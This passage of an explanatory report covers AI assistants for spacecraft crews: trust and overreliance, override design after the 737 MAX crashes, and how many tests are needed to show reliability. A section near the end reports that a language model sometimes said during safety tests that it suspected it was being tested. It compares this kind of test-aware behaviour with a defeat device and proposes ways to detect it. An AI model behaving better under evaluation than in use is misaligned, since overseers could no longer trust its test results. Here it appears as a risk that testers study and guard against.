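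Trust in the assistant grew with use, according to Selva. People started from different levels, but most came to trust it fairly quickly, though technical problems sometimes set them back. He does not find this surprising, since the assistant was nearly always right. A couple of commercial pilots were more reluctant to rely on it. They felt responsible for the outcome, and at least one was also the mission's commander. Two or three people are too few to say anything about pilots in general, but their reluctance matters because commanders would have to approve an assistant's proposals on a real ship.

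In a later study by the same team, *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2025), 30 people diagnosed anomalies with an assistant of high, medium or low accuracy. Each person had one session in which the assistant explained its recommendations and one without explanations.

People diagnosed anomalies better when they got explanations. They also trusted the assistant more, felt more confident in their answers and reported better situational awareness. The assistant's accuracy affected their performance, perceived workload and confidence, but had no significant effect on their trust in it.

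It is worrying that an explanation raised people's trust while a change in how often the assistant was right made no clear difference to it. The second finding also seems at odds with what Selva told TWiT about later studies, in which trust rose and fell depending on whether Daphne got the answer right.

The two accounts may be compatible. Trust could fall after each mistake and recover after each success without producing a clear difference in the averages at the end of a session. The study was also small for detecting such a difference, with ten people at each level of accuracy. If their trust scores varied as much as those of the 12 students in the first experiment, two groups would have had to differ by about nine points for the difference to be statistically significant, roughly twice the gap between the students and the individual HERA sessions. The study suggests that a crew's trust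 is a poor measure of how good its assistant is, but it does not show that people ignore mistakes.

### A chatbot in the Utah desert

Daphne-AT matches faults to a fixed list, while Harmony, an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo language model, could respond to almost any question. Seven people tried Harmony before and during a two-week simulated mission at the Mars Desert Research Station in Utah.

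Hilgers, Vanderdonckt and Vatavu (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction in Space*, held one session in an ordinary room a week before the mission and three more on its fourth, eighth and twelfth days. By the last session, the participants were outdoors in heavy suits and very tired. They asked questions aloud about 15 imagined situations, from a dislocated shoulder and a broken water supply to making pancakes from dehydrated ingredients, and the assistant, Harmony, answered by voice. The researchers had first built a model that could run on a local computer, but during the mission they used OpenAI's model directly because its answers were faster and more relevant. A crew near Mars could not do that unless the ship carried the model.

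The participants liked Harmony. On a scale from −3 to 3, their average ratings were positive for every aspect of the experience in every session. As the mission went on, they found it more attractive and more stimulating, but less useful and less dependable, and they had less faith in the quality of its information. Ratings on the questionnaire's "trust" scale rose, but despite its name, that scale measures whether people think their data are safe.

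Hilgers and colleagues suggest that the participants' sense of control fell because Harmony's answers were too similar and did not vary in detail. Beginners wanted fuller instructions, while people who knew the subject preferred a short summary. This is a design problem for a crew assistant because the same astronaut may be an expert on the water system and a beginner in medicine.

Participants rated the quality of each answer from 0 for a failure to 5 for a complete and correct one, and the average was 3.7. They were satisfied with the first answer 71 per cent of the time. The pancake recipe scored best, at 4.7. The question about purifying water after a technical failure, one of the few that resembled a life-support fault, scored worst, at 1.9, and only two of the seven people were satisfied with the first answer.

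They also stated their confidence in each answer. It averaged 66 per cent overall and 69 per cent for the water question, the second highest of the 15, although they rated that answer lowest. It is unclear why. With seven participants it may be a quirk, but it is another reason to be careful with questionnaires about trust.

The study can't show how isolation affected the way people used the assistant. Each session of the mission used a different set of five questions, so a drop in the ratings might reflect harder questions, more tiredness or fading novelty. Nobody worked without Harmony for comparison. The quality scores reflect how good an answer seemed to the person who asked, and somebody who needs advice on hypothermia may not recognise a mistake. GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations behind current models, which would probably give better answers, but the crew would still have to judge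 them.

### Wrong advice, real danger and the power to act

The HERA crews worked with an assistant that was nearly always right, so the trials could measure only the effect of good advice. Dutta and colleagues did test inaccurate advice, but in short diagnosis tasks with participants who had not spent weeks learning to rely on the assistant. The first wrong answer might be dangerous precisely because it follows a long run of correct ones.

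The students' results give a rough idea of how accurate an assistant has to be to help. They resolved 54 per cent of the anomalies alone and 82 per cent with nearly perfect advice. If wrong advice always made them fail, an assistant that was right in a fraction *a* of cases would give them a success rate of 0.82 × *a*, which is better than working alone only if *a* is above about 66 per cent. If they sometimes noticed the mistake and recovered, a less accurate assistant would still help.

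An assistant's mistakes matter more for crews like those in HERA. If its good advice hardly improves on the emergency chart, even rare errors could leave the crew worse off. An assistant for trained astronauts therefore has to show a benefit on faults the chart does not cover, where its advice is also most likely to be wrong.

Nobody in these trials faced real danger, either. Selva points out that his team could not actually raise the carbon dioxide or lower the oxygen, and that everyone knew it. People who fear for their lives may follow the assistant without checking, or ignore it and do what they practised. A crew breathing bad air may also think less clearly. Researchers can imitate some of this with time pressure, noise and lost sleep, but no ethical trial can reproduce it fully.

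An assistant with the power to act would be easier to test. Neither Daphne-AT nor Harmony could operate anything, so their trials could not show whether a crew would notice a wrong action in time or remember to use its override. HERA's anomalies are simulated, so software could carry out the steps on simulated equipment and get them wrong without hurting anyone. Researchers could have some crews approve every action and give others a minute to veto each one, much as Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki did with a simulated nuclear plant. They could also find out how a commander who was reluctant to take the assistant's advice responds when it starts to act on its own.

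## When crews rely on an assistant too much or too little

Crews need calibrated trust, which means relying on an assistant as much as its reliability in the current situation justifies. Without it, a crew may accept wrong advice or ignore correct advice. A commander who always takes the assistant's advice is only as safe as the software, and one who never takes it gains nothing from the assistant.

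A crew needs to know how often the assistant is right on each kind of fault, not just on average. Suppose a crew practises 50 listed faults, on which the assistant is right 95 per cent of the time, and five combined faults, on which it is right half the time. Its overall score is about 91 per cent. If the crew trusts every answer to that degree, it will trust the assistant slightly too little on the listed faults and far too much on the combined ones.

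*Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of UK air traffic control, describes "trust contours". Controllers learn from their own and their colleagues' experience where a tool works well and where they need a workaround, and they keep adjusting. A crew of four on a new ship would have little shared experience and could not easily make up for this during an emergency. In a small study by Storath (2022), pilots refused to work out in the moment how far to trust a system and wanted one whose trustworthiness was guaranteed. Nobody can guarantee that for unfamiliar faults, so crews have to learn an assistant's weak points beforehand.

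### Which answer comes first

Some of the best recent evidence on how experts make decisions with AI advice under a time limit comes from doctors. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. They had a time limit for half of the images.

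The AI made the experts more accurate overall. But in about 7 per cent of cases, an expert who had been right without the AI accepted its wrong estimate. The time limit made these errors larger but not more frequent.

Researchers often measure the influence of advice as follows:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If an astronaut thinks the ship has 40 minutes of cooling left, the assistant estimates 60, and the astronaut settles on 50, the astronaut has given the advice a weight of 0.5. According to Rosbach and colleagues, people typically give advice a weight of about 0.3, although 0.5 is generally reasonable when the advice is independent and well intentioned. In their experiment, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's first estimate did. The time limit increased the AI's influence, but the expert's estimate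 still counted for slightly more. Giving the two nearly equal weight is sensible if the AI estimates about as well as the expert, but dangerous if the expert gives the AI's worst estimates that same weight.

The opposite failure was more common in an experiment on emergency medicine. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 medical providers limited time to decide whether simulated injured children needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. Participants made about 55 per cent of decisions correctly without help. With a display that summarised the case and then recommended a treatment, they made 64 to 68 per cent correctly, even though a quarter of the recommendations were wrong.

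Many participants had decided before the recommendation appeared. In 66 decisions, they had already chosen a wrong answer when they saw a correct recommendation, and they kept the wrong answer in 51 of them. Wrong recommendations changed only 2 of 31 correct answers. Twelve participants ignored the recommendations. Some thought the recommendations lacked nuance, and others did not trust a system if they did not know how its developers had trained it.

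Mastrianni and colleagues review two earlier experiments which suggest that people with less time tend to stick with whichever answer comes first. This may explain why the two groups of doctors behaved differently. In one experiment, people saw an AI's prediction at the start, and those with less time were less likely to move away from it when it was wrong. In the other, people made their own decision first, and those with less time were less likely to change it when the AI disagreed.

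A crew could rely too much or too little on the same assistant, depending on how quickly it replies. If it replies within seconds of an alarm, the astronauts may settle on its diagnosis before looking at the readings. If it takes several minutes, they may already be carrying out a different plan and ignore it. A late reply would be more useful if it began with the evidence against what the crew was doing. One emergency physician said that a conflicting recommendation was useful even when wrong, because "it forces me to stop and think".

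### Explanations and extra time

Explanations do not always help people tell good advice from bad. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on AI predictions more when language models explained them. Much of this added reliance was on wrong predictions, and overall accuracy did not meaningfully change. People were best at telling right predictions from wrong ones when they saw no explanation. The most persuasive explanations also slowed them down considerably.

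In the Daphne-AT team's 2025 study, by contrast, explanations helped people diagnose spacecraft faults. The kind of explanation may matter. An astronaut can check a list of the readings behind a diagnosis, whereas a persuasive paragraph may only make the diagnosis sound more convincing.

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reports that pressure can either improve or worsen people's judgement about when to rely on advice, and that explanations only sometimes offset the harm. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes offering supporting explanations mainly when a person's trust is low. This was expected to reduce ignored advice without an equal rise in blind acceptance. A spacecraft assistant would first need a reliable way to tell that an astronaut distrusted it, and it might then give the most support for its advice when the astronaut was right to disagree.

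Giving people more time does not fully prevent overreliance. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that when the stakes were higher, people thought for longer but tended to defer more to wrong advice. Zhang found that lay users doing simple tasks relied too much on AI recommendations when decisions were hard and after repeated use. Both conditions would apply to a crew facing a difficult fault two years into a mission.

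Pilots may get more from an assistant that helps them throughout a decision. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), 32 professional pilots had to decide where to divert a flight. They decided faster when they had continuous support as well as recommendations, and their comments favoured help with gathering information quickly. Hickman (2026) describes an assistant of this kind, which finds relevant emergency information much like a very advanced text search. Stanford engineers and the US Air Force Test Pilot School tried it in a simulator and aboard a Learjet. It usually takes a pilot less time to check whether a page applies than whether a diagnosis is right.

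### When most alarms are false

Crews learn to ignore an assistant that often raises false alarms, even if it never misses a real fault. Suppose a serious fault occurs on five days of a 1,000-day mission. The assistant detects all five, but it also raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the other days. That is about 50 false alarms, so only one alarm in 11 is real.

An astronaut who ignores an alarm will be right ten times out of eleven, and each harmless outcome will make ignoring the next alarm seem more sensible. The habit is strongest when the crew is busy, because checking a probable false alarm means leaving work that certainly needs doing.

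Designers would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 0.5 per cent of days to make half the alarms real. They could require stronger evidence before an alarm sounds, but the assistant might then detect some real faults too late. Alternatively, the assistant could run a second, independent check before sounding the alarm. If that check ruled out 90 per cent of the false alarms and none of the real ones, about half the remaining alarms would be real. The delay from the check would be acceptable for a slow temperature drift, but not for a sudden loss of pressure.

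Designers can also separate requests to check something from alarms that require action. An astronaut who spends two minutes checking a valve that turns out to be fine will probably lose less trust in the assistant than one who puts on a mask and leaves the module after a false alarm.

### More automation and worse recovery

Excessive trust is hardest to correct when the system has worked well for a long time. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarise a 2014 meta-analysis of this problem led by Onnasch. The lumberjack effect, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder, is that more automation improves performance while it works but leaves people worse off when it fails.

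The meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. It divided the work into four stages: collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system counted as more automated if it did more of the work within a stage or took over a later one. On a spacecraft, an assistant might collect temperature readings, diagnose a jammed valve, recommend using a bypass and open the bypass.

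For each experiment, the researchers ranked the systems by degree of automation and by how people performed with them. They then calculated the correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, between the two rankings.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance in routine work | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
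| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |

People generally did better at routine work with more automation, but worse when they suddenly had to take over. The difference was largest in six experiments where the more automated system chose an action as well as analysing information. In those experiments, the correlation between automation and performance was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for taking over. A likely reason is that people who choose actions themselves stay familiar with what the system is doing.

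These correlations measure how consistently the rankings agreed, not how much performance changed, so −0.90 does not mean that people lost 90 per cent of their ability. The individual results suggest that only two of the six experiments measured recovery. Most participants in the meta-analysis were students.

The experiment most relevant to spaceflight is probably one by Li, Wickens and colleagues, in which people controlled a simulated robotic arm. Of the studies in the meta-analysis, it appears to show the greatest gains in routine work and the clearest loss of awareness as automation increased.

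If the boundary between analysing and choosing is real, it is a problem for the middle position. Designs like the one by Lopez-Francos and colleagues restrict the assistant's ability to carry out actions. But an assistant that recommends an action has already done part of the choosing, even if an astronaut has to approve it. To keep the crew practised at choosing, the assistant might sometimes present its diagnosis and the options without recommending one.

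Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, doubt that the effect applies to professionals. They had licensed crews carry out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear plant's control room. With more automation, the crews were more aware of the situation and handled failures no worse. In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning had argued that results from simple tasks may not carry over to complex systems because the two differ in kind.

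Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested their claim. The automation that guided crews through procedures kept working; the failure was a valve in the plant that did not close. Operators could answer the awareness test's questions about which readings were important without knowing their current values. Operators also reported feeling more "out of the loop" with more automation. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment could have missed a real effect on performance.

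The first of these objections is the most important for spacecraft. In the nuclear experiment, the automation worked and the equipment failed, which would probably be the usual case on the way to Mars. Professionals coped well, which is reassuring, but we can infer little from this about how a crew would cope if the assistant itself failed. Wickens and colleagues accept that the effect's relevance to real workplaces is still an open question. In 2024, Skraaning and Jamieson published a classification of automation failures, which could help future experiments distinguish the two cases.

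### Three years without practice

A crew can also fail to recover simply because nobody has done the job by hand for a long time. About five urgent failures are expected in three years, so even if the four astronauts took turns leading the response, each would lead only once or twice. An assistant that handled most of the diagnosis would leave them with even less practice.

*Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions* (Anderson, 2026) warns that relying too much on AI could weaken the problem-solving skills a crew needs if the AI fails. It also describes research at NASA's Johnson Space Center on how spaceflight affects people's ability to take manual control during a simulated lunar landing. Changes in balance and thinking could make an astronaut worse at taking control, even with regular practice.

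Astronauts could keep up their skills by practising on board, but their time is limited. One hour a week would give each astronaut about 156 hours over three years, or less than 16 hours for each of ten systems. The crew would have to spend that time mainly on skills they could not relearn during an emergency, such as flying the ship, isolating a leak or restoring power without the assistant.

Some drills should include an assistant that is wrong or switched off. The crew could first write down a diagnosis, then see the assistant's answer and decide whether to change theirs. They would practise their judgement and learn where the assistant tends to fail. But requiring this in every real emergency would be unwise. Mastrianni and colleagues note that people who must commit to an answer first can become less likely to accept AI advice, whether or not it is right.

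None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis gave people this kind of practice with failing automation, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty in recovering comes from automation itself and how much from never having seen it fail.

### What astronauts want from an assistant

Anderson also surveyed NASA's astronauts and analog astronauts, who take part in simulated missions on Earth. She sent the survey to 123 people in June and July 2025. Twenty-seven answered the first questions and 25 finished, and her text uses both totals. Seventeen of the 27 had experience as analog astronauts, and eight had flown in space.

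She first asked about the AI's general role in decisions. About 59 per cent chose collaboration, 52 per cent chose human-driven decisions with AI as a tool, and nobody favoured fully autonomous decisions. The percentages add up to more than 100, so respondents could evidently choose more than one role.

The respondents then considered the assistant's operating level, reliability, transparency and override in four scenarios:

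1. **Life support.** The AI would maintain the cabin's temperature, pressure and humidity, and ration food and water. Respondents generally preferred it to act as an "assistant" that carries out commands under supervision. In a separate question, most would accept only a minimal risk of AI failure in life support.
2. **Routine tasks.** These included checking propellant, trajectory and equipment, and inspecting the ship for damage. Supervised assistance was again the usual preference. An error here might often leave time for correction, though a wrong propellant reading could still become serious.
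3. **A failed carbon dioxide scrubber.** A backup was already running, and the AI could help diagnose and repair the primary unit. The crew therefore had some time, which suits an assistant that investigates while people decide. Respondents put more emphasis on near-perfect reliability in these later, more serious scenarios.
4. **A hole in the hull.** A micrometeorite had struck the ship, and air was escaping quickly. Respondents still wanted a human override, although the crew might have little time to use one. This is the scenario in which a preference for supervision is hardest to reconcile with the need to act.

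Respondents' preferred operating level varied somewhat between scenarios, but in each one almost all of them wanted a human override. In one scenario, 23 of the 25 respondents (92 per cent) wanted the AI to be free of errors at least 99 per cent of the time. As many as 21 (84 per cent) wanted fully explainable decisions.

Anderson describes the scenarios as increasing in severity, but life support came first and routine checks second, so the order does not isolate the effect of danger. She calculates a margin of error of about 17.6 percentage points, which assumes a random sample. But the respondents volunteered, and people with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to do so.

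The answers are useful evidence of what a crew would accept, but they do not show that supervised AI is safer, because a person who prefers to approve every action can still approve a wrong one. The respondents also did not have to make these choices during an emergency such as a cabin leak.

The respondents' comments suggest ways to make an assistant acceptable. Several wanted to train with it in many situations, and all wanted to help develop it. One wanted brief explanations during an emergency and more detailed ones later. Another suggested basing the permitted risk on whether a person could step in before an error did serious harm. That would be better than setting one autonomy level for the whole ship, because a crew has more time to correct a bad exercise schedule than a wrongly opened vent.

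### An override that works in time

NASA also expects astronauts to be able to take control. The 2017 edition of its human-rating requirements, which a spacecraft must meet before it carries NASA crews, covers three kinds of control:

- The crew must be able to monitor, operate and control systems where this is necessary to carry out the mission, prevent a catastrophe or prevent an abort.
- The crew must be able to override higher-level software and automation, such as an automatic abort or change of configuration, provided that switching to manual control would not itself cause a catastrophe.
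- The crew must be able to steer the spacecraft manually, except during the part of the ascent through the atmosphere when the limits on structure and heating leave no benefit in doing so.

The condition on overriding software is sensible but hard to design for. If an astronaut stops an assistant halfway through moving coolant from one loop to another, both loops might have too little coolant. Designers would need to decide at which points the astronaut can safely interrupt the sequence, and what the system should do if the command to stop comes between those points.

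The crew also needs time to notice the problem, understand it, choose the right control and use it. The vehicle then needs time to respond. If an error causes irreversible harm within 30 seconds, an override that takes 40 seconds in total cannot prevent it.

In two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, an override existed but did not work well enough. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both, false readings from a single sensor triggered software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail, to push the nose down.

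Pilots could counter MCAS with electric switches on the control column, but it could act again five seconds after they released the switches. They could stop it for good by cutting power to the motor that moved the stabiliser. However, Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and the faulty sensor also set off several other warnings, so a crew might not recognise in time that they needed to cut the power. The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed. A different crew had met the same fault in that aircraft the day before, cut the power and landed safely.

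The Ethiopian crew had more information, because Boeing and the FAA had told pilots after the first crash to use the cut-off switches. They cut the power, but that also disabled the motor they needed to move the stabiliser back. They could now move it only with a hand wheel, which was extremely hard to turn because of the forces on the tail at high speed. After power to the motor returned, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the crew could not recover.

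Overriding an automatic system can mean stopping, reversing or replacing what it is doing. The cut-off switches could stop MCAS, but the crew then had no workable way to reverse what it had already done. A spacecraft assistant could create the same problem if the command to stop it also disabled the pump or valve needed for the repair.

Boeing expected pilots to react faster than they sometimes could. A US House committee reported in 2020 that federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds, but one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result catastrophic. Spacecraft designers should time how quickly astronauts respond when they do not know which fault is coming, include some who have just woken up, and assume that the slowest of them will be on duty.

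Boeing later changed MCAS to compare two sensors, act only once per event and leave pilots enough control to counter it with the control column. These changes limited the harm the software could do and improved the pilots' chances of stopping it. For a crew assistant, the equivalent would be a limit on how far it could move a valve before waiting for a person.

### Predictability and trust

MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, followed fixed rules, but the Lion Air pilots could not anticipate its actions because they had never read those rules. Once it had a false sensor reading, it kept repeating the same wrong action. Strict procedure makes an assistant predictable only if astronauts know its rules and can see which rule it is applying and which readings triggered that rule.

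A rule-bound assistant is easier to trust the right amount if its crew can learn where it fails. They can learn, for example, that it handles a blocked filter well but cannot tell a real leak from a particular sensor fault, and they can expect it to make the same mistake next time. The main danger is that, after a long run of correct responses, they will follow a rule in circumstances it does not fit.

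A flexible assistant could notice those circumstances and warn the crew, and it could answer an astronaut who disagreed. But a software update might change how reliable it is, so a crew that had learned its weak points before launch might have to relearn them. One of Anderson's respondents would freeze the AI for the mission, so that people on Earth could run checks and simulations on an identical copy. However, a frozen assistant would keep any flaws that engineers discovered after launch.

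Designers can keep some parts of a flexible assistant's behaviour constant. For example, it could always present its evidence and uncertainties in the same order and request permission in the same way. Even when astronauts could not predict its recommendation, they would know where to look for a mistake and which actions required their permission.

Another of Anderson's respondents would accept a system that could not explain every decision, as long as it was shown to outperform people. The crew could then base its trust on results, but somebody would have to collect those results before launch and report them separately for each kind of fault.

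## Whether an assistant's judgement can be tested before flight

Engineers can check a written procedure before launch by reading it. A procedure for restarting a pump might have 12 steps and three yes-or-no checks, which allow at most eight routes through it. An engineer can follow each route on paper, check that each step follows sensibly from the last, and then run all eight in a simulator.

Frank (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes PLEXIL, a language that NASA and Carnegie Mellon University developed for writing plans for a spacecraft's computer to carry out. Engineers can formally validate how PLEXIL runs a plan. The same sequence of events always leads to the same result, so one run of each route through a plan is enough to find out what the software will do.

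An assistant that composes its own responses has no fixed list of paths for engineers to check. It may receive any combination of sensor readings and crew messages, and it may propose any sequence of commands. Engineers cannot predict its answers by inspecting the billions of parameters in its language model, so they have to test it on a sample of faults, count its mistakes, and estimate how it would do on other faults.

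### How many tests are enough

Let r be the assistant's reliability, meaning its chance of handling a randomly chosen fault correctly. If the tests are independent, its chance of n successes in a row is rⁿ. Engineers want a run of successes so long that an assistant with a reliability below r would probably not achieve it. At 95 per cent confidence, such an assistant may have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck:

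rⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(r)

For a reliability of 99 per cent, this is −2.996 divided by −0.01005, or 298.1, so the assistant has to pass 299 tests without a failure. Engineers can approximate this number by dividing three by the failure rate they will accept.

The table also shows how long it would take to see that many real cases at the space station's rate of 1.7 urgent incidents a year.

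| Reliability to show | Tests without a failure | Years of station incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 17 |
| 99% | 299 | 176 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 1,762 |
| 99.985% | 19,971 | 11,748 |

At that rate, the station would have had about 43 urgent incidents in 25 years. An assistant that had handled all of them correctly would have shown only that it was at least about 93 per cent reliable.

One mistake makes the test much longer, since an assistant that fails once needs 473 tests in total to show 99 per cent reliability. Even an assistant that is right 99.9 per cent of the time has about a one in four chance of making at least one mistake in 299 tests.

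The count also applies to only one mix of faults. To show that the assistant is 99 per cent reliable on each of ten kinds of fault, engineers need 299 clean tests of each kind, or 2,990 altogether. After a software update that could change the assistant's behaviour, they would have to start again unless they could show that the old results still held.

### What NASA's 99.985 per cent measures

The last row of the table uses a figure from a study by NASA's Engineering and Safety Center of how large a Mars crew should be. The figure is the crew's success rate in responding to unforeseen failures, not a reliability requirement for AI. It counts only failures that leave little time to act and could result in the loss of the crew or the mission.

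The analysts tried success rates of 90, 95, 98 and 99.985 per cent, and only the highest brought the estimated likelihood of losing the crew or the mission below 0.1 per cent. They did not calculate the minimum rate needed, so a rate slightly below 99.985 per cent might be enough.

NASA estimates a more than 99 per cent chance of at least one failure on the way to Mars. If failures are independent, that implies an average of at least 4.6 per transit. If every unsuccessful response led to a loss, the crew would have to succeed at least 99.978 per cent of the time to keep the chance of a loss below 0.1 per cent. If only one unsuccessful response in ten led to a loss, 99.78 per cent could be enough. This calculation is rough, but it suggests that the required success rate depends heavily on how often the ship can survive an unsuccessful response.

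The 99.985 per cent standard also applies to the astronauts and their tools together. If the crew caught and corrected nine out of ten of the assistant's mistakes, an assistant that was right 99.85 per cent of the time would be enough to meet it. Engineers could show that the assistant was that reliable with 1,996 error-free tests instead of 19,971. But they would also have to show that crews catch 90 per cent of mistakes, which would take at least 29 planted errors, all of them caught. Astronauts who know that a trial includes planted errors will probably check more carefully than they would two years into a mission.

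### What a simulator can supply

Observing 299 real emergencies would take 176 years, which is too long to wait, so most of the evidence has to come from simulation. If each simulated emergency lasts half an hour, one simulator can run 2,995 of them in about two months, and ten can do it in less than a week.

Simulators also let researchers repeat an emergency with one thing changed. Frank describes a NASA experiment using a simulated deep-space habitat. Crews and flight controllers worked through the same scenarios with communication delays of 1.2 seconds to five minutes, both with and without AI tools for planning and managing faults. Longer delays generally increased their workload, and the tools reduced it.

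Researchers know the right answer in a simulation because they chose the fault, but on a real spacecraft they often don't. Over seven months, station astronauts used NASA software on 22 occasions to manage a water-quality analyser and a set of laptops, work that ground teams normally do. The crew and software together reached 88 per cent success on the analyser, but the researchers could not score the laptops the same way because they had no reliable record of what was wrong. Even 22 successes out of 22 would have shown only about 87 per cent reliability.

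Engineers can create many new test cases by combining known faults, which is useful because some emergencies that look unfamiliar are familiar faults occurring at the same time. But engineers cannot test every combination. NASA's ACAWS, a fault-diagnosis tool for the Orion capsule, covered about 3,500 ways parts could fail, which form 6.1 million pairs. Testing the pairs alone, at one minute each, would take more than 11 years.

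### Faults missing from the simulator

To test ACAWS, NASA combined normal data from the Orion programme with fault signatures, the patterns of readings that faults should produce. The tool's test team developed those signatures with support from NASA's flight operations staff. Flight controllers who evaluated the tool thought it would help them understand failures faster. The test was a sensible way to check whether ACAWS recognised faults its designers expected, but it could reveal little about faults they had not thought of.

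More tests of the same kind don't solve this problem. Suppose a simulator covers 95 per cent of the emergencies a ship will face, and the assistant handles 99.9 per cent of those correctly. If it is right only half the time on the remaining 5 per cent, its overall reliability is 97.4 per cent. Testers would still measure 99.9 per cent, and nobody would know that the simulator covered only 95 per cent of emergencies.

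An agency could reduce this blind spot by hiring engineers who had not helped build the assistant, and having them invent faults and keep them secret. It could also delete a known fault from the assistant's reference material and see whether the assistant can work it out from the readings. Old incidents such as the station's 2013 cooling failure would make realistic tests, but a language model may have read about them in training and remember the solution. Engineers would have to change the details enough that remembering the published account would not help.

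Testing an assistant on secret faults would not reveal a connection between systems that the simulator's builders had overlooked, so the assistant could still pass by choosing a repair that would overload another system on the real ship.

### When 300 tests count as 30

The formula for the number of tests assumes that each one provides new information. Suppose engineers write 30 fault scenarios and make ten versions of each by changing the time of day, the crew's wording or the size of a leak. They have 300 tests, but an assistant that passes one version of a scenario will probably pass the other nine.

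Survey statisticians adjust for this kind of overlap with a simple formula:

effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of tests, m is the number of versions of each fault, and ρ is the correlation between results on versions of the same fault. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 tests are equivalent to about 55 independent ones, and a perfect score shows roughly 95 per cent reliability instead of 99. If the assistant always gets either all ten versions of a fault right or all ten wrong, the 300 tests are equivalent to only 30, and a perfect score shows about 90 per cent.

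Running the same scenario again adds little, because the models that de Curtò and colleagues tested nearly always gave the same answer each time. Engineers should therefore put most of their effort into writing scenarios with different faults.

### When a model recognises a test

A language model may also behave differently if it can tell that an emergency is simulated. Clues could include readings that are too tidy, a fault that begins at exactly noon, or a crew that never mentions everyday things such as meals. In 2025, Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model sometimes wrote during safety tests that it thought it was being tested. If a model is more careful in tests than in flight, its test results will be better than its performance in flight.

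An assistant might behave differently when it detects a test, as some simpler software has been designed to do. Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run their pollution controls fully only then. Researchers discovered the difference by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. Engineers could similarly hide a simulated fault in real telemetry and compare the assistant's performance with its results in obvious simulations. If it did equally well in both, they could put more weight on the simulations, although it might still have noticed that something in the telemetry was false.

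Astronauts would need to practise emergencies during a long mission, perhaps with the assistant taking part. The assistant could then make the opposite mistake and take a real fire for a drill. It might propose a step that is harmless in a drill, such as pretending to close a valve. Designers would need to mark drills with a signal that the assistant could not confuse with anything else, and keep the real controls disconnected until the drill ended.

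### Matching the evidence to the harm

Under graded assurance, engineers demand more evidence for functions that could do more harm. They might accept 29 tests without a failure for an assistant that finds manuals, 299 for one that recommends repairs, and many thousands for one that can vent cabin air on its own. Aviation already grades software this way, from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety. *Ensuring Responsible AI in Space and Earth Observation* (2025), a policy brief from the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA), likewise recommends explainability and traceability in proportion to risk.

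The harm a function can do depends on the situation. Finding a manual seems a harmless task, but it could be dangerous for the assistant to open the procedure for the wrong loop when the crew has four minutes to isolate an ammonia leak. The risk also depends on how often the crew uses the function. If they used it ten times a day for three years, an assistant that was right 99.9 per cent of the time would still make about 11 mistakes.

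Grading also doesn't make the hardest functions easier to test, and it might lead an agency to withhold them from the assistant. A verified monitor that blocks unsafe commands could spare engineers some testing, but only where they know which commands are unsafe.

### Arguing that the system is safe

Since no single test can settle the matter, engineers can combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, they might claim that an assistant will not cause a permanent loss of cooling. They would then have to support four further claims:

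- The assistant cannot move a coolant valve without permission. Engineers can prove this by checking the software that grants permission.
- It rarely recommends the wrong valve. The evidence would come from sampled tests.
- The crew usually notices a wrong recommendation. Researchers would need trials with astronauts.
- The crew can reverse a wrong movement before the damage becomes permanent. Engineers can time this on the real hardware.

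A safety case makes it easier to see which claim has weak support and who has to improve it, but it can still be wrong. If the argument needed all four claims, and each independently had a 95 per cent chance of being true, the argument would have about an 81 per cent chance of holding. A premise such as Boeing's expectation that pilots would respond quickly to MCAS can undermine an otherwise careful argument.

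UNOOSA recommends safety cases before deployment and reports after incidents. It also wants companies to log an AI's decisions and have people try to make onboard autonomy fail. Where communication is quick, it favours human approval of decisions. For deep space, it favours human supervision of the AI, with dependable safeguards such as a safe mode or a verified handover to a human operator.

This advice is reasonable but not binding, and most of the brief concerns satellites and the images they collect. UNOOSA does not discuss which decisions people could delegate to an AI in advance. The designers of a Mars ship would have to decide this for every fault that could do serious harm before an astronaut responded.

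### Letting the assistant watch first

In shadow mode, an assistant receives live data and makes decisions, but the spacecraft does not carry them out. Engineers then compare its decisions with what people did. This tests the assistant on real readings, noise and interruptions without letting it damage anything.

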